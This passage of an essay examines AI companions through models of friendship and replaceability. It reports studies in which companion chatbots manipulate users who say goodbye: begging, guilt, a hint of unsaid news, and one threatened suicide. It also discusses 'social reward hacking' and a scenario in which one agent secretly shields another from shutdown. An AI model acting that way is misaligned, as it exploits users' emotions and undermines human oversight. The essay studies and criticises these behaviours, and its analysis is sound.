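Suppose a subscriber brings in £10 of profit a month and has a 0.95 chance of renewing each month. By the formula for the value of a partner, she is worth 10/0.05 = £200 to the company. Now suppose her AI companion encourages her to join a choir, where she makes friends, and her chance of renewing falls to 0.8. She is then worth £50, so the company loses £150 if she joins the choir, even though it benefits if she stays alive and able to pay. This is an inference from Barclay's reasoning. A company may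 have other reasons to care about its users, such as the law or its employees' consciences.

Some companion apps press users to stay when they say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six apps with 200 short conversations each. GPT-4o wrote the user's messages and ended each conversation with a goodbye. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, produced none. Flourish focuses on wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, so its incentives may explain the difference, but one app is not much evidence. The test also could not show whether the companies designed these replies or the models learned them in training.

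In a further experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. Another 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app:

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Extra seconds spent | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
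| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people talking longer. Curiosity explained the effect when the chatbot hinted at something more, and anger made people send more messages without staying much longer. Enjoyment did not explain the effect. De Freitas and colleagues examined 250 of the conversations that continued and found that three quarters of the users had repeated that they wanted to leave.

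A company's interest in long relationships with its users discourages only the kinds of manipulation that they notice and resent. According to the last column, begging and grabbing would drive many people away. But the hint of one more thing was the most effective reply, and it did not make people any more likely to say they would leave the app.

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Some of the companions claimed to need the user's care, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. Such messages imitate a friend in a crisis, which is when people who value a friend are most willing to make sacrifices. The sample is too small to show how common these messages are. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) recommends that companions avoid expressions of vulnerability or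 suffering that make users protective, unless the benefit outweighs the harm.

Encouraging attachment to an AI did not improve people's emotional or social health in a four-week experiment by Kirk and colleagues. Participants talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity so that some versions sought a relationship with the user and others avoided one. People with relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and were keener to have an AI companion in future. Across all versions, 23% of participants showed a pattern of wanting the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that relationship-seeking versions produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people, compared with relationship-avoiding ones. These effects are modest, though a month is short compared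 with most friendships.

### What if every partner is replaceable?

In Barclay's inequality, hidden help is worth less as f, the chance of finding an equally good replacement, rises. In the earlier crisis example, saving an irreplaceable partner was worth 24 units. Saving her is worth 0.24 units if f is 0.99 and nothing if f is 1.

Many artificial agents could be in this position. If a program can buy computing time from any of a thousand identical suppliers, it loses nothing when one fails. It has no reason to help that supplier in secret, although it may help in public to attract others. Software agents are also unusually easy to replace, because an operator can often start a fresh copy of a failed agent at once.

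Shared history can make a partner harder to replace. Suppose an equally capable replacement is always available, but provides no benefit for the first five rounds while it learns to work with its new partner. If each round has a 0.95 chance of being followed by another, the established partner is worth about 9 units more than the newcomer, so the same rescue is worth about 5.4 units. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, similarly expect users to find an AI harder to replace as it learns more about them.

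A companion app differs from the program buying computing time because a new customer does not displace an existing one. On Tooby and Cosmides's account, a person has room for only a limited number of friends, but an app can talk to millions of people at once. The company therefore loses money whenever a user leaves, however many others sign up. This may be why companies with huge numbers of users still try to keep each one.

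AI companions could also make friends more replaceable to each other. Suppose Ruth gets 10 units of benefit from Maria's friendship and could get 2 elsewhere, so her stake in Maria is 8. If an AI can supply another 5 through conversation and advice, her stake falls to 3. Ruth would then have less reason to help Maria in a crisis, even if she was as fond of her as ever on ordinary days. This is also an inference. The month-long trial found no clear effect on participants' social health, but it did not measure what they would do for a friend in trouble.

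### When users cannot replace the model

The reaction to OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o showed how attached users can become to a particular model. The company launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and replaced it with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default in August 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

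*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One student complained that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts over eight months and used a language model to sort them. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 36.7% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, and 28.2% mentioned the lack of an equivalent alternative. Only 2.3% of all the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about finding a substitute.

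These users had a stake in GPT-4o and acted to protect it, although the model could not reward them for this. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes others who tried to make their own replacement. But people who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. The stakes were very unequal, because some people found the model irreplaceable while it mattered little to the company's business.

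In *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), one researcher warns that users may oppose the withdrawal of a model that responds well to their emotions. Their opposition could be a safety problem if the model had a serious fault. But users also had reasonable complaints about how OpenAI treated them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admits in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* that suddenly removing models people relied on was a mistake. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o partly because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model. When it withdrew GPT-4o a second time, it gave them two weeks' notice.

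### Can readable rules replace costly signals?

Maria can show that she values Ruth by giving up something that a fair-weather friend would keep. An AI cannot easily do this, because it can sit up all night with a million people at once and lose very little. If it tells Ruth that it will always be there for her, its promise resembles the signals in Quillien's simulations that required no sacrifice and stopped being evidence of commitment.

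Software might not need such signals if others could read its rules. Suppose an agent's code makes it rescue its partner whenever the rescue uses less than 12 units. A partner who can read the code and confirm that the agent is running it doesn't need a gift. The agent's records could also show whether it checked how many units the rescue would use before helping, which is what Ruth looks for in the envelope game. But a readable promise never to leave could attract partners who intend to exploit it, so the rules would need exceptions for abuse.

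This might work for simple agents, but it would be much harder for language models. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and nobody can read a model's commitments from them. A company can publish the principles it uses in training, but users still have to find out whether the model follows them.

The company that runs an AI companion might change its model at any time. In February 2023, the company behind Replika removed sexual roleplay from the app, and users who had talked to their companions for months described them as cold or as a different person. Lange argues that the commitments of friendship normally depend on three conditions: what each friend contributes must come from that friend, no outsider may control how either friend behaves, and no outsider may replace one of them while the relationship appears to continue. AI companions fail all three. Lange compares them to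 Christian in the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, who courts Roxane with words that Cyrano supplies. Roxane cannot hold Christian to the promises because they were never his, and she cannot hold Cyrano to them because he is not the man she is talking to.

A useful commitment would therefore have to bind the company. Lange recommends advance notice and independent review of changes to a companion's personality, and a way for users to take their conversation history elsewhere. If users ran the companion on their own computers and controlled how it behaved, no outsider would have this power over it.

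Letting users leave easily could also be a costly signal. Suppose each customer is worth £200 to a company, and 90% would stay even if they could take their history to a competitor. Letting customers take their history would then lose the company an average of £20 per customer. A company that would keep only half its customers would lose £100 per customer. If the offer attracts new business worth £50 per existing customer, only the first company gains by making it. Users could then infer from the offer that most customers would choose to stay, just as the mother learned from the camp-mate's gift of meat. Nobody has shown that the market for AI companions works like this.

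### How could agents be made to stand by a failing partner?

Much of the help an AI can give uses few resources, so the banker's paradox often does not arise. Answering Ruth's questions about chemotherapy at three in the morning is more like holding out a branch than nursing her for eight months. The paradox does arise when help uses something scarce, such as money or computing power. For example, a user who loses her job may also lose her AI companion because she can no longer pay for it. If 2% of users were in this position at any time, the others could cover their fees by paying about 2% more.

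Agents that depend on one another would face the same problem. In the earlier example, a rescue used up 12 units but was worth only 4.8 when an equally good replacement was 80% likely, so helping was a net loss. Designers could try to change this in several ways, but none of the estimates below comes from an experiment with real agents.

One option is to make switching expensive. Barclay notes that contracts and slowly formed bonds give people a greater stake in the partners they have. If an agent has to pay k whenever it replaces a lost partner, the rescue is worth

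0.6 × [(1 − 0.8) × 40 + 0.8k] = 4.8 + 0.48k.

An agent does better by helping once the charge, k, is more than 15. But a charge this large would also keep agents with partners who cheat them, unless they could leave those partners for free. It would be worse still if companies used the same method on people, because users who could not afford to leave would have even less protection against manipulation.

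Designers could instead give agents need-based rules like the Maasai's *osotua*. The simulated herders had to follow these rules, and designers can impose them on agents in the same way. But an agent's owner could profit by changing its rules so that it always asked for help and never gave any. Someone would have to check both the agents' rules and their claims of need.

A third possibility is a common fund. Suppose 100 agents each have a 2% chance of a crisis in any round, and each rescue uses 12 units. The fund then needs an average of 24 units a round, or 0.24 from each agent, and no agent needs a stake in any other. However, if all the agents depend on the same data centre and it fails, like a drought that strikes every herd, they will need 1,200 units at once, which is 50 rounds of contributions. Owners may also take more risks when they know the fund will cover a rescue.

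If a failing software agent has no welfare of its own, its partners can abandon it without doing wrong, as long as the people who rely on it still get what they need. Designers cannot treat a sick or unemployed user the same way.

### Who might be harmed by a loyal AI?

People expect a friend to favour them, sometimes in ways that harm others. Suppose an AI gives its user's welfare ten times as much weight as a stranger's. It will then let a stranger lose almost 10 units of welfare so that the user gains 1. If it advises a million users this way, strangers could lose a great deal overall.

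An AI may also advise both people in a quarrel. If Maria and Ruth quarrel over the bakery and ask the same assistant for advice, it cannot be a loyal ally to both. Taking sides is central to friendship in DeScioli and Kurzban's account, but an assistant used by both women would do better to be fair.

Loyalty could also make AI systems harder to control. Corrigibility, a classic principle of AI safety, is that people should be able to change a system or shut it down without resistance. Kirk and colleagues argue that a companion violates this principle if it uses emotional pressure to stop a user from ending the relationship, and they cite reports of chatbots that discouraged users from deleting them. The theory of stakes suggests that the same problem could arise between agents. If one agent benefits from another's continued operation, it has a reason to protect that agent from being shut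 down, and to do so secretly. Secret help of the kind we admire when Maria pays Ruth's rent would be dangerous in a system that people are trying to supervise.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, tries to limit loyalty in both respects. It tells Claude to give weight to the interests of people it isn't working for. It also generally puts human oversight above Claude's other values for now, because a model's values may turn out to be wrong. If Anthropic asks Claude to stop an action, Claude may object but should not resist.

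### Should an AI act as a friend at all?

Kirk and Gabriel argue that we should judge an AI partly by how it changes its user over time, which they call socioaffective alignment. They do not reject relationships with AI, but a system that simply gives people what they want may also be shaping what they want. They call one danger "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to increase something like conversation length at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing.

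Kirk and colleagues describe three dilemmas. An AI may have to choose between what the user wants now and what would be better for her later. Its help with her decisions may make them less fully her own. And it may relieve her loneliness while making her less inclined to seek human company. The researchers think a well-designed AI could help people become more like who they want to be, but they do not claim to have resolved these conflicts.

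Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a good friend, because they benefit and not because they feel compelled to. Users may rely on Claude in ways they would approve of on reflection. If someone depends on it for emotional support, it can give that support while showing that it cares about her having other sources of help. Claude is meant to be concerned for the user's welfare, even when that would lead her to use it less. Anthropic still earns money when people use Claude, so its stated aims alone cannot show whether welfare or revenue takes priority when they conflict.

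Others object to AI companionship itself. As Lange summarises the debate, Sparrow and Brown argue that AI companions hide the social causes of isolation, and Bryson is sceptical because people make and own AI systems. Danaher, however, argues that friendship with robots is possible, and Nyholm thinks that relationships with them can be genuine but unequal. Lange argues that, whatever an AI is or feels, there is a strong, though not always decisive, moral reason against encouraging users to expect the commitment of a friend when a company can rewrite that friend at will.

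The accounts of human friendship give some support to this objection. Ruth can rely on Maria partly because Maria would lose something irreplaceable if Ruth died. An AI may lose nothing, and its maker would lose one subscription. Ruth can still benefit from the AI's advice and company, whatever the reason for them. But it would be a mistake for her to let her human friendships lapse because an AI had promised always to be there.

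### Evolving care or specifying it directly

Selection may have produced sincere care in people because, over many years, friends could tell it from pretence. AI developers also select, by rewarding some responses in training and keeping the models that customers prefer, and the traits this produces depend on what they measure.

Kirk and colleagues note that developers typically train models on people's reactions to single conversations. In their trial, participants first rated relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but the difference had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Training on first impressions would therefore favour a kind of warmth that people later value less. This may already be happening, since the researchers found that relationship-seeking behaviour had increased across 100 models released between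 2023 and 2025. The #keep4o protests suggest that selection can also occur when users' attachment to a model keeps it available for longer, although in this case the effect lasted only six months.

The alternative is to decide what care should involve and train a model to show it. Anthropic mostly explains the values it wants instead of giving Claude fixed rules, because it thinks a model can learn the wrong lesson from a narrow rule. For example, a model that must always recommend professional help when someone is upset may learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. With this approach, developers don't have to wait for care to evolve, but training still involves selection. They have to reward responses that appear caring, and a model could learn to appear caring without being concerned about the person.

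Developers could combine the two approaches by specifying the user's welfare as the aim and then selecting models by how people are doing months later, including those who have stopped using them. If an AI companion helped a lonely user make friends and she then cancelled her subscription, her case would count as a success.
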